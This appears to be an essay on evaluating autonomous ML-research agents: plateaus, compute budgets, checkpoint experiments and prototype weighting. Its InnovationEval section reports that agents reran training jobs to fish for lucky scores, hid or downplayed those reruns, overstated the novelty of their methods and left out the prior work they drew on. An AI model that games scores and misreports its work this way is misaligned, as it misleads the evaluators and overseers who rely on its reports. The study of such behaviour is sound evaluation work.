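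The table gives the average step at which each agent first reached its best validation score, and the share of its final improvement that came in steps 51–100. The last two columns split this share between the nine tasks where improvements were easiest to find and the nine where they were hardest.

| Agent | Search strategy | Average step of best score | Gain from second half | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
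|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | tests a list of separate ideas | 48.7 | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| OpenEvolve | evolves populations of programs | 70.9 | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 71.8 | 32% | 25% | 39% |
| AI Scientist v2 | tree search in four planned stages | 74.2 | 30% | 20% | 39% |
| AIDE | tree search with repair of failed code | 79.1 | 12% | 5% | 18% |
| Autoresearch | keeps any change that raises the score | 91.2 | 19% | 9% | 29% |

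With blind search, the best score would come at step 50.5 on average. If scores follow a bell curve and the starting code is as good as an average attempt, about 10% of the gain would come in the second half of the run. AI Scientist v1 comes very close to both numbers. It is also the agent most like blind search, because it lists its ideas at the start and the result of one doesn't influence the next.

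The other five agents reached their best scores much later. With 54 runs per agent, chance would move the blind-search average by only about four steps, so even OpenEvolve's 70.9 is much further from that average than chance would explain. Runs by agents that build on earlier results should end on a long plateau less often than blind-search runs.

Late improvements were often small, however. Autoresearch typically found its best result nine steps before the end, but it had already made four fifths of its gain by the halfway point. So late progress, or the lack of it, can be a poor guide to whether to buy more compute or stop.

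On the harder tasks, five of the six agents made a larger share of their gain in the second half. Runs with more late gain also tended to finish higher on these tasks, although the correlation was weak (0.24). On the full set of tasks there was no such relationship. Halfway scores are therefore least reliable where improvements are rare. (The split between easier and harder tasks comes from the same runs, so it describes what these agents found, not how hard the tasks are in themselves.)

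The halfway score also differs somewhat from what a 50-step run would have achieved. AI Scientist v2 spends the first 30% of its steps on a basic implementation and tuning before trying more creative changes, so with a budget of 50 steps it would have started those changes at step 15 instead of step 30. Some late gains may be noise, because the table uses validation scores. Validation and test improvements differed by 0.025 to 0.045 on average, while the agents' average improvement was 0.13 to 0.19.

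### When the agent, not the compute, causes the plateau

Both models assume that the agent keeps trying new things at a steady pace. Many real plateaus begin when it stops doing so.

An agent may run out of ideas that its setup lets it try. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project that made quick gains and then hit a long plateau, during which the agent kept proposing plausible variations that almost never helped. Progress resumed only after the researchers let the agent take a wider range of actions. Without that change, more GPU-hours would probably have produced more variations like these.

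An agent can also settle on one approach even when it could find better ones. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming task. The runs plateaued at scores from 68 to 100, and considerable extra compute did not close the gaps. When a language model compared the programs, those from a single run mostly resembled one another. The plateau at 68 was good evidence against continuing that run but no evidence against starting a new one, since the same agent had scored much higher in other runs.

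The search strategy matters too. A seventh agent in FML-bench, AdaptiveSearch, starts out like Autoresearch but adds as many as three new lines of work when 50 steps bring almost no gain. With the same 100 steps, it improved by an average of 0.071 on the harder tasks, compared with 0.035 for Autoresearch. The researchers designed it after seeing the other agents' results on these tasks, so its advantage may be smaller on new ones. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), one system started more slowly than two others but kept improving after both had largely levelled off. In both studies, agents plateaued while the tasks still allowed further improvement.

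Long runs also fill the context window, the text a language model can consider at once. On *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of research tasks, gains typically levelled off after about nine hours, which the researchers link to agents losing track of their accumulated work. Agents used much of the later compute for retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. Cai and colleagues tried to fix this on 11 tasks by periodically clearing the agent's conversation but keeping its files. This raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the same token budget.

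The flat part of a curve sometimes contains almost no experiments. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents optimizing GPU code with a budget of one billion tokens. Their last improvement came at 231 million tokens. After that they kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools. The last three quarters of the budget are therefore almost no evidence of what further experiments would have found.

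Agents often stop before their time runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent ended 66% of the runs itself, typically after about a third of the allotted time. Such a run looks like a long plateau when plotted up to the deadline, and these early endings account for 28% of the slowdown in the average AutoLab curve. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Similar runs that continued past that point gained another 4.8 points out of 100.

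Noisy validation scores, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues blamed for the decline of long searches, can also create a false plateau. One lucky score may be higher than the scores of later versions that are actually better, so the curve stays flat while the agent's work improves. If an agent overfits to the validation data, the curve keeps rising while the test score doesn't improve.

### What a long plateau predicts

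Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the length of a plateau predicts a run's near future. They compared runs by the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget, so that task difficulty and model ability could not explain the differences. Besides AutoLab, they used 724 runs on FrontierSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour limit.

Each time the wait since the last new best doubled, the odds of another one in the next 2.5% of the budget were multiplied by 0.92 on AutoLab and 0.74 on FrontierSWE. With blind search, the factor would be 1. AutoLab is close to that, but on FrontierSWE a long plateau is a sign that another improvement soon is less likely. Improvements that followed longer plateaus were not detectably smaller on either benchmark.

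The further a run lagged behind other runs on the same task, the more it tended to improve next. A run 10 points behind the others gained 2.4 more points than they did over the next tenth of the budget on AutoLab, and 3.0 more on FrontierSWE. In one case, two runs had both been flat for about a tenth of the budget. The run at 65 points later gained 22.7, and the run at 91 gained 1.0. Comparing a run's score with what other runs have reached on the same task therefore helps evaluators interpret a plateau.

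The gap between a system's score and the maximum possible score is a weaker guide to whether more compute would help. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested five coding systems by continuing from the same saved starting points with budgets of 0.5 to 16 million tokens. Each doubling up to 4 million added 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points. Going from 4 to 16 million added less than 0.3 points in total, even though the systems still scored only 7–12%.

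Averages over many runs are easier to interpret than single curves, because jumps at different times blend into a smooth line. *EdgeBench* (2026), which doesn't let agents stop early, found that average scores across 134 tasks follow a regular S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. According to Zheng and colleagues, 31–43% of each model's gain between hours 2 and 12 came after hour 6. The figure would be 39% if every doubling of time brought the same gain, so average scores were still rising roughly logarithmically, even though many of the individual curves may have been flat.

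### What one late discovery shows

A late discovery shows that an agent can still improve after a long plateau, and that a shorter run would have missed the improvement. But a single discovery is weak evidence of how often this happens. Under the constant-rate model, one discovery in $H$ GPU-hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from $0.025/H$ to $5.6/H$. For the invented ten-hour run, the rate could be anywhere from one discovery every 400 GPU-hours to one every two. If one of five runs makes a late discovery, the 95% interval for the true share of runs that do so is 0.5% to 72%.

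A late discovery needs no special explanation. If discoveries happen at a constant rate, a run's only discovery is equally likely to fall anywhere in the run, so one in ten falls in the last tenth. Evaluators can also create late discoveries by accident if they end each run soon after it succeeds, since every success will then appear near the end.

Extended runs can mislead in a similar way, because people rarely choose them at random. Suppose half of all runs reach the deadline with a promising job unfinished, and 40% of these would gain from more time, compared with 10% of the others. Evaluators who extend only the promising runs will see gains in 40% of them, but extending every run would produce gains in only 25%. Extending the most disappointing runs may also exaggerate the benefit, since runs that lag behind their siblings tend to gain more. If agents decide when to stop, the longest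 runs will be those in which the agent still had something to try.

When success usually comes late, how evaluators divide the extra compute also matters. In *SEAR* (2026), agents wrote programs to control robots, either in one long session or in three sessions, each a third as long. On the hardest tasks, the long session worked better for models whose first success typically came after a short session would have ended. Models that succeeded sooner did better with three short sessions.

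### Copying a run at a checkpoint

Evaluators can test directly whether more compute helps by copying a run partway through:

1. Before the run starts, they choose a checkpoint, such as hour 10 or the first time the agent goes three hours without a new best.
2. At the checkpoint, they save everything the agent needs to carry on, including its code, trained models, logs and conversation.
3. They make copies and assign them at random either to stop and submit or to continue with extra compute.
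4. They score every submission on held-out data and compare the two groups.

All the copies share the same run up to the checkpoint, so any luck before that point cancels out of the comparison. Evaluators should wait until the checkpoint to tell the agent whether it will continue, so that the prospect of more time doesn't change its earlier plans. If they can extend only some of their runs, they should choose which ones at random to avoid favouring the promising ones.

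The test can also separate kinds of extra compute. One copy might get more hours on the same GPU, another the same number of GPU-hours on four GPUs at once, and a third more hours with a cleared conversation. A fresh run with the same extra budget shows whether starting again is better. In Zheng and colleagues' replays of recorded AutoLab runs, continuing beat a fresh start by 6.2 points even after 30% of the budget had passed without improvement. The replays could not show what happens when an agent that has stopped is made to continue, because that would take new runs.

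For the invented agent, comparing 10 GPU-hours with 40 this way takes 40 GPU-hours per checkpoint, while two separate runs would take 50. But several copies from one checkpoint show only how much that run could still improve, so evaluators also need checkpoints from separate runs.

Zhang and colleagues showed that such copying works in practice. They saved their system's state at two points while it was optimizing a program, where the score is the number of processor cycles and lower is better. From each checkpoint they ran three continuations of 100 million tokens. The score fell from 1,218 cycles to an average of 1,192 in one case, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and from 1,197 to an average of 1,170 in the other, with a standard deviation of 14.2. The usual 95% interval is about 6 cycles either way for the first gain and 35 for the second, where the margin is larger than the gain. They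 were comparing versions of the system, so they had no group assigned to stop, but the score at the checkpoint serves the same purpose when the evaluation has little noise.

Copies of the same run can also diverge sharply. Cai and colleagues made four copies of a run on a shape-packing task after it had used 71% of its budget, and cleared the conversation in each. Three copies stayed close to the existing solution, while the fourth switched to a very different approach and finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for ordinary runs. If they had continued the run only once, they would most likely have missed that approach.

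The extension also has to be long enough, because an effect that builds up slowly can look negligible in a short one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, letting agents see each other's work made results only 5 to 11 cycles worse over 100 million tokens. In a full run of one billion tokens, the same change made the result 224 cycles worse, although that figure rests on a single run with the change.

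## Epoch AI's InnovationEval: two agents with 3,000 GPU-hours each

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an AI agent can make a machine-learning discovery comparable to one that people have already made. Two agents got 3,000 GPU-hours each and neither came close. The final scores alone can't show whether they failed because they had too little compute. Better evidence comes from how the agents spent their hours and from Epoch AI's later tests of agents that already knew the answer.

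### The task

Epoch AI asked two agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to each invent a technique as good as a new way to train language models from a recent paper, which neither had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The technique had to be for post-training, the stage in which developers further train a model that can already predict text, for example to solve problems. It also had to beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent came up with the ideas, wrote the code, ran the training jobs and analysed the results until it succeeded or gave up. Each worked in a sandbox without internet access.

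This is a harder test than raising a score by any available means, where better settings may be enough. The target is also demanding because Epoch AI chose a published success, and the comparison leaves out the GPU time other people spent on post-training ideas that failed. An agent could fall well short of the paper and still do as well as a typical human project with the same budget.

### How SDPO works

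The paper's method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

A common method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the credit

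$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so GRPO discourages the whole of a program that has one bad line. If all four answers fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

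But a failed program often produces more information than a zero, such as an error message that names the line where it divided by zero. SDPO uses that information:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The checker returns feedback, such as an error message. If it returns only right or wrong, SDPO uses a correct answer from the same group of attempts as the feedback.
3. The same model reads the question together with the feedback, and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. In this role it is the "self-teacher".
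4. Training makes tokens more likely if the self-teacher rates them higher than the model originally did, and less likely if it rates them lower.

The credit for a possible token $y$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the token, $x$ is the question, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far.

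In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The model writes one that includes $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The self-teacher then gives a lower probability to only a few tokens of the original answer, around the mistake. If it reduced one token's probability to a tenth of the original (an invented figure), that token's credit would be $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. A token whose probability stayed the same would get zero.

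Recalculating probabilities is much faster than writing new answers, so SDPO adds little to the training time. It also needs only small changes to existing GRPO code. Training must not adjust the self-teacher directly, or the self-teacher would drift towards the student and stop using the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues found training much more stable when the self-teacher changed more slowly than the student, and when they used a symmetric measure of the difference between the two.

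On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The table gives SDPO's lead on those tasks, in percentage points, for two models after one and five hours of training.

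| Task | Qwen3-8B, 1 hour | Qwen3-8B, 5 hours | Olmo3-7B, 1 hour | Olmo3-7B, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +7.3 | +6.4 | +28.3 | +23.3 |
| Physics | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.6 | +2.8 |
| Biology | +15.5 | −3.1 | +12.4 | −3.0 |
| Materials science | −2.2 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| Tool use | +3.1 | +0.8 | +4.4 | −2.9 |

SDPO led in nine of the ten comparisons after one hour and in seven after five.

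### The scores

Owen and Bye express an agent's result as a share of SDPO's gain over the baseline:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{SDPO's score} - \text{baseline}}$$

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods Sol had access to, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar wall-clock times and counted only the part of the method that the task's rules allowed, the figure fell to 15% of SDPO's gain.

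To see why the time adjustment matters, suppose the baseline scores 60 after five hours of training and SDPO scores 70. A slower method scores 63.5 after the same number of training steps, but it takes eight hours to complete them and has reached only 61.5 after five. Its share of SDPO's gain over the baseline is 35% at equal steps and 15% at equal time. Comparing at equal time is usually fairer, since people using the baseline could also train for the extra three hours.

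These shares may correspond to small differences in accuracy. If the gap between SDPO and the baseline were 7.6 points, as on LiveCodeBench, 35% of it would be 2.7 points and 15% would be 1.1. If the gap were 3.6 points, as on science and tool use, 15% would be about half a point. Training noise could easily produce a difference that small, so showing that Sol's remaining gain was real would require repeated training jobs.

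### Rerunning jobs for lucky scores

Both agents inflated their results. When they struggled to make progress, they reran training jobs that were nearly identical to earlier ones, which could make a useless method look better through random variation. This is selection on noise, and the transcripts show that both agents recognized that the reruns would falsely raise their scores and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

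Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and only for some of the metrics. Sol didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, meaning that the agents pursued the score rather than its purpose, but they leave open how far it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Both agents also exaggerated how new their methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that their reasoning had drawn on.

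Choosing the best checkpoint is fair as long as each method gets the same number of chances. Hübotter and colleagues, for example, report the highest score that each method reached within the time limit. An agent that reruns only its own method gives that method extra chances. If scores vary between identical jobs with a standard deviation of one point, keeping the best of five runs would, on average, make a method that has no effect appear to achieve 15% of SDPO's gain on LiveCodeBench.

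The reruns also suggest that the agents were short of good ideas, or of the ability to develop the ones they had, rather than compute. An agent short of GPU time has ideas waiting to be tested, but these two used some of their time on jobs that tested no new idea. But the reruns also mean that the agents used less than their full budgets on real search, so their failure is weaker evidence about what 3,000 well-used GPU-hours could have found.

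### Agents that already knew the method

AI companies released two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, while Epoch AI was finishing its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Owen and Bye therefore expected the task to be easier for these models.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched for "SDPO" in the starting code. Owen and Bye believe that memorization explains most of Astra's score. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned the attempt after several experiments had negative results. It then presented a different change as its main new idea, although that change contributed little to its score.

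Epoch AI also reran Fable 5 with the text of the paper, which is a cleaner test than relying on memorization because a model may remember only part of a paper. Neither Fable 5 with the paper nor the two newer models matched the original SDPO score. Owen and Bye conclude that executing ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them.

That conclusion makes it less convincing to argue that more GPU-hours would help by letting an agent try more ideas and so improving its chance of finding a good one. Fable 5 with the paper had the good idea from the start and still fell short. The original Fable 5 run might well have failed in the same way even if more GPU-hours had led it to SDPO's central idea.

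More compute could still help with execution. A correct version of SDPO may perform badly if the learning rate is wrong or the self-teacher changes too fast, and an agent has to run training jobs to find that out. A problem like this may have caused Fable 5.1's negative results. A larger budget might have let it look for the cause, but it would also have had to decide that the search was worthwhile.

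The follow-ups have other weaknesses as evidence. All three agents fell short, but three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, even assuming the agents had equal chances. The task asked for something new, which may have discouraged agents from reproducing a method they knew was someone else's. Astra didn't mention SDPO, which fits this explanation but also fits others. Hübotter and colleagues report SDPO with the best settings they found, so their scores probably include a little luck, and an exact reproduction would tend to score slightly lower.

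### What 3,000 GPU-hours can buy

Each training run in the SDPO paper's science and tool-use experiments took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. If the training runs in InnovationEval were about that size, 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for 125 of them. An agent could test about 40 ideas with three seeds each. If it already had the right idea, it could test every combination of three values for each of three settings in 27 training runs, using 648 GPU-hours.

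Shorter jobs would have let the agents run more experiments on the same budget. SDPO was usually ahead after one hour of training, and on chemistry with the Olmo model it led by 28 points. An agent that tried something like SDPO on that task would have noticed the gain even with a lot of training noise, so discovering it didn't require a very large experiment. But smaller models might have hidden some of the gain, because SDPO's gains on programming problems grew with model size. One-hour jobs would also have given the wrong ranking for Qwen on materials science, and in biology SDPO would have had a large lead with both models that disappeared later in training.

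By this measure, the budget looks large enough to recognize SDPO and tune it. It is harder to judge whether it was large enough to come up with SDPO. Running each of the 30 combinations of model, task and method in that part of the paper once would take 720 GPU-hours, well within an agent's budget. But that figure excludes the compute used to search for good settings and to test any earlier ideas that Hübotter and colleagues dropped. Calculating a compute multiplier would require knowing how much compute the human discovery took in total.

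An agent may also use less than its full budget. Owen and Bye mention "thousands of dollars' worth" of GPU time. At about $3.25 per GPU-hour, the price Zhou and colleagues paid in the Athanor campaign, the full 3,000 hours would cost around $9,700. That phrase could therefore describe a run that used all its hours or one that used a quarter of them.

Agents vary widely in how much of their budget they use. R&D World reports on another test, in which two research agents had $3,000 each but spent only $1,130 and $1,235. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. A GPT-5.6 Sol run on the same test spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with about 100 hours left. The first two agents didn't need a larger budget, but the Sol run could at least have used one.

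### What the two failures rule out

Suppose both agents used their full budgets and discovered methods as good as SDPO at the same constant rate. The two runs then amount to 6,000 GPU-hours without a discovery. By the constant-rate formula, the 95% upper limit on the rate is $\ln 20 / 6{,}000$, or about one discovery per 2,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the chance that another 3,000 GPU-hours would bring a discovery is

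$$1 - e^{-3000/2000} \approx 78\%$$

So even after the two failures, one more run of the same size could still have a good chance of succeeding. The upper limit on that chance rises to 89% if reruns and unused hours reduced the real search to 4,000 GPU-hours, and to 95% if they halved it to 3,000. The limit is also 95% for either agent considered alone, because each had only one run.

But 78% is the top of a range that starts at zero, so quoting it as the likely benefit of more compute would be a mistake. One way to get a single estimate is to treat every possible discovery rate as equally plausible before the test. This makes more compute look better, because it gives a lot of weight to very high rates. After 6,000 GPU-hours without a discovery, the estimated chance of one in the next 3,000 is then one in three.

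Narrowing the range with more runs would have been expensive for Epoch AI. Lowering the upper limit from 78% to 10% would take about 85,000 GPU-hours without a discovery, or roughly $280,000 at the Athanor price.

### Why more hours would probably have helped little

The constant-rate model assumes that the agents make discoveries at a steady rate, but both agents eventually stopped looking for a better method and started rerunning methods in the hope of a luckier score. If their discovery rate had fallen close to zero by then, a longer run would mostly have produced more reruns. Their rate could still have been high earlier, so the 78% limit is correct within the model but a poor guide to what a longer run would achieve.

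A shortage of GPU time doesn't explain the other evidence very well either. Sol's only real gain apparently came from existing methods, the budget looks large enough for an agent to recognize and tune SDPO, and agents that already knew SDPO still fell short of its score. Each of these facts has some other possible explanation.

One result from outside InnovationEval shows that automated search can make large gains in post-training when it runs many experiments. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically runs language models' ideas as experiments and uses the results to guide an evolutionary search. Within ten rounds, it found a post-training recipe that scored 69.4% on mathematical reasoning, against 48.0% for a GRPO baseline. It also found a recipe that cut the time to pre-train a small language model to a target score from 35.9 minutes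 to 19.7.

However, the post-training search used a model of only 1.5 billion parameters and a different baseline, and any recipe that raised the score counted as a success. InnovationEval required a new method that could match a specific published advance. Extra GPU-hours may help an agent find better settings without helping it find better ideas. The results may also differ because an evolutionary search is programmed to keep generating new candidates, whereas Fable 5 and Sol could decide to rerun an old job.

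Epoch AI would probably learn more from giving Fable 5 another 3,000 GPU-hours for a new run than from extending the old one. A new run might start from a different idea, while an extension would continue from the point where the agent was already searching through checkpoints for a good result. Several smaller runs with the paper provided would also help. If Fable 5 usually reproduced SDPO when it had more hours to tune it, compute would seem to limit its execution. If it kept failing with most of its budget unused, the problem would be how it does research.

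## How much weight to give prototyping runs

Evaluators rarely get a test right the first time. They try it on an agent, find that the instructions are unclear or the scoring code crashes, fix the problem and try again. These prototyping runs can each take as many GPU-hours as a final run, and many produce a score.

Counting six prototypes alongside two final runs would quadruple the sample, but prototypes can mislead, because evaluators make them under changing conditions and often choose afterwards which ones to mention. The alternative, doing more final runs, takes a lot of compute whenever the test involves training models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts a comparison of four baselines on The Well, a scientific machine-learning benchmark, at 3,840 H100-hours, so five repeats would take 19,200.

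### When prototypes can count as ordinary runs

Evaluators can pool prototypes with final runs, meaning that they count both equally, if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent uses the same version of the same model.
- The task is the same, including the starting code and data.
- The prompt is the same, with no hints added or removed.
- The agent has the same tools and the same internet access.
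- The budget is the same in GPU-hours, calendar time and tokens. If evaluators stopped a prototype early, it was a shorter run.
- The same code scores the result on the same held-out data.
- The evaluators include every prototype that meets the other conditions, whatever its result.

Seemingly minor differences in settings can change a score substantially. Anthropic reported 65% for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to evaluation settings, but often can't trace them to a specific setting because benchmark administrators don't report the prompt or temperature they used.

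Evaluators can easily break the last condition by accident. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its runs. If evaluators make six prototypes, all six will fail only about 5% of the time, but if they make ten, at least six will fail 63% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the report mentions only "six failed prototypes". Evaluators also tend to scrutinize a surprising success more than a failure, so they are more likely to find a flaw in it and set it aside.

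Selection can also happen partway through a run. The AI company Prime Intellect starts at least three runs for most entries in its test of agents that speed up the training of a small language model. After 24 hours, the company continues the best run if it looks promising. This is a sensible way to see how far an agent can get on a limited budget, but the continued run is no longer typical.

### When evaluators change the task because of a prototype

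If evaluators make a task easier because the agent failed in prototyping runs, those failures understate how well the agent would do on the new version. A successful run overstates how well it would do if the agent exploited a loophole that evaluators closed as a result.

A test in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* shows how much a change in the starting program can matter. Agents had to shorten the training of an image classifier while keeping its accuracy at 94%. The evaluators meant all of them to start from the fastest known program, which took 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 could not improve on it, so the evaluators gave those two models an older program that took 2.59 seconds, and disclosed the change. An agent that cuts the older program's time by 20% reaches 2.07 seconds, which is an improvement on that program but still slower than the fastest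 one. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence about the chance of success on the easier version.

Prototyping runs can give a biased success rate even when the changes between them have no effect on the agent. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time on every version of a task, and the evaluators keep adjusting the prompt until a prototyping run succeeds, then freeze the task and start the final runs. The last prototyping run is always a success, and on average 40% of the prototyping runs in a series succeed, twice the true rate. Leaving out the last one doesn't remove the bias, because all the earlier ones failed and the measured rate would be 0%.

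The bias is in the opposite direction if evaluators want a test that current agents cannot pass and keep making it harder until a prototype fails. If an agent succeeded half the time on every version, the share of prototypes that fail would average 69%.

The safest solution is to count only runs that start after the evaluators have frozen the task. If they changed only things that could not have affected the result, such as the format of a log file, they can reasonably keep the earlier runs too.

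### What medical researchers have learned from pilot studies

Medical researchers face a similar problem with pilot studies, the small trials they run before a main trial. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, argues that pilots are usually too small to show how well a treatment works. If 15% of 40 patients respond, the 95% interval for the true response rate is about 7–29%. The estimate may also be biased unless researchers run the pilot exactly like the main trial, with the same kind of patients and analysis.

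Sim reports that Westlund and Stuart simulated researchers who run a main trial only if the pilot's estimate exceeds the smallest effect worth having, set at 0.25 standard deviations. A treatment with no effect passed 19% of the time, and one with a true effect of 0.20, just below the minimum, passed 43% of the time. A treatment with twice the minimum effect failed 19% of the time. Evaluators who use a few prototypes to decide whether a larger GPU budget is worth testing can likewise expect to test some budgets that don't help enough and reject some that do.

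Pilots that lead to a main trial also tend to overestimate the effect, since researchers are more likely to go ahead after a lucky result. Similarly, if evaluators run a large-budget test only when a large-budget prototype did well, the benefit of the larger budget will probably look smaller in the final runs than in the prototype.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial for psychologists, calls pilots "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes but good for trying out a procedure. Pilots can still rule out extreme effects and give a rough idea of the noise, which helps evaluators decide how many final runs to make.

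The noise estimate needs a safety margin because it also comes from a small sample. The protocol for an HIV counselling trial, *Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff*, plans with the upper 90% confidence limit of the standard deviation instead of the estimate itself. For six prototypes with a sample standard deviation of $s$ and normally distributed scores, that limit is $1.76\,s$. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the evaluators would plan about three times as many final runs as they would using $s$. With twelve prototypes, the limit falls to $1.40\,s$, and they would need about twice as many.

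### Counting a prototype as part of a run

If prototypes resemble the final runs but don't match them exactly, evaluators can give them partial weight. Sim accepts pilot results as one input to a Bayesian model, which starts with a prior (a statement of how plausible each possible value is) and updates it with data. A standard way to discount the older data is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) defines it in this way:

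$$\pi(\theta \mid D_0, a_0) \propto L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown quantity, such as the agent's success rate, and $D_0$ is the prototype data. The likelihood $L$ is the probability of $D_0$ given $\theta$, and $\pi_0$ is the prior before any runs. The weight $a_0$ ranges from 0, where the prototypes have no influence, to 1, where they count as much as final runs.

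For results that are simply success or failure, a weight of one half makes each prototype count as half a run. Suppose the evaluators start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. If all $n$ final runs and all $n_0$ prototypes fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/(n + a_0 n_0 + 1)}$$

The extra 1 comes from the uniform prior, which has the same effect on the bound as one more failed run. So for two failures, this formula gives a bound of 63%, while the earlier one, which uses no prior, gives 78%.

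The table shows the upper bound after two failed final runs and six prototypes.

| Weight of each prototype | All six prototypes failed | One of the six succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 49% |
| 1 | 28% | 43% |

The choice of weight can more than halve the bound, so evaluators should make it before they see the final results. They can't rely on the data to set the weight. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) examines models that estimate the weight along with the other unknowns. In typical versions of these models, the estimate doesn't settle on 1 even when both datasets are very large and agree. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) gives a formula for the best weight, but it requires knowing how much the old and new conditions differ, which a handful of runs cannot show.

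In practice, evaluators choose the weight by judging how similar the runs were. They can also weight each prototype differently, an option that *From priors to performance* (2026) includes in its comparison of methods. If three of the six failed prototypes matched the final set-up exactly and three used an early prompt, weights of 1 and 0.25 respectively would give an upper bound of 36%.

The same comparison covers a method that mixes a prior based on the old data with a vague one and uses the new data to adjust the weight on each. In a simplified version, the evaluators might start 50% confident that the six failed prototypes are fully comparable to the final runs. Two failed final runs would raise that confidence to 70% and put the upper bound on the success rate at 46%. Two successes would lower the confidence to 8%, so the prototypes would have little influence on the estimate. This protects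 against prototypes that turn out to be unrepresentative, but two final runs are weak evidence about whether they were.

Changing the weight given to prototyping runs does not correct for selective reporting. Six failures that the evaluators picked out of ten prototypes are a biased sample, even at half weight.

### What prototypes can add to an explanation

Prototypes that don't qualify for pooling can still help explain why an agent failed. Suppose the invented image-classifier agent never looks at its training images in six prototypes and two final runs, and stops each time with GPU-hours left. If a shortage of compute caused half of this agent's failures, the chance that all eight would have some other cause is 0.4%. Differences between the runs can strengthen this evidence, because a failure that recurs under three versions of the prompt is less likely to come from the wording of one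 of them. To use prototypes this way, the evaluators need to read the transcripts of all the runs, including the ones that don't fit the explanation.

Prototypes often have smaller budgets than final runs, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of whether more compute helps. Suppose four prototypes with 10 GPU-hours score 64%, 65%, 63% and 64%, and two final runs with 40 GPU-hours score 64% and 65%. If everything else is the same, the extra compute raised the average by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to +2.4. A five-point gain is still possible, even though it falls outside this interval. If the larger budget gave the agent a 20% chance of noticing the wrong labels, there would still be a 64% chance that both final runs missed them. The evaluators may also have made the task harder after the prototypes, which would hide a benefit from the extra compute.

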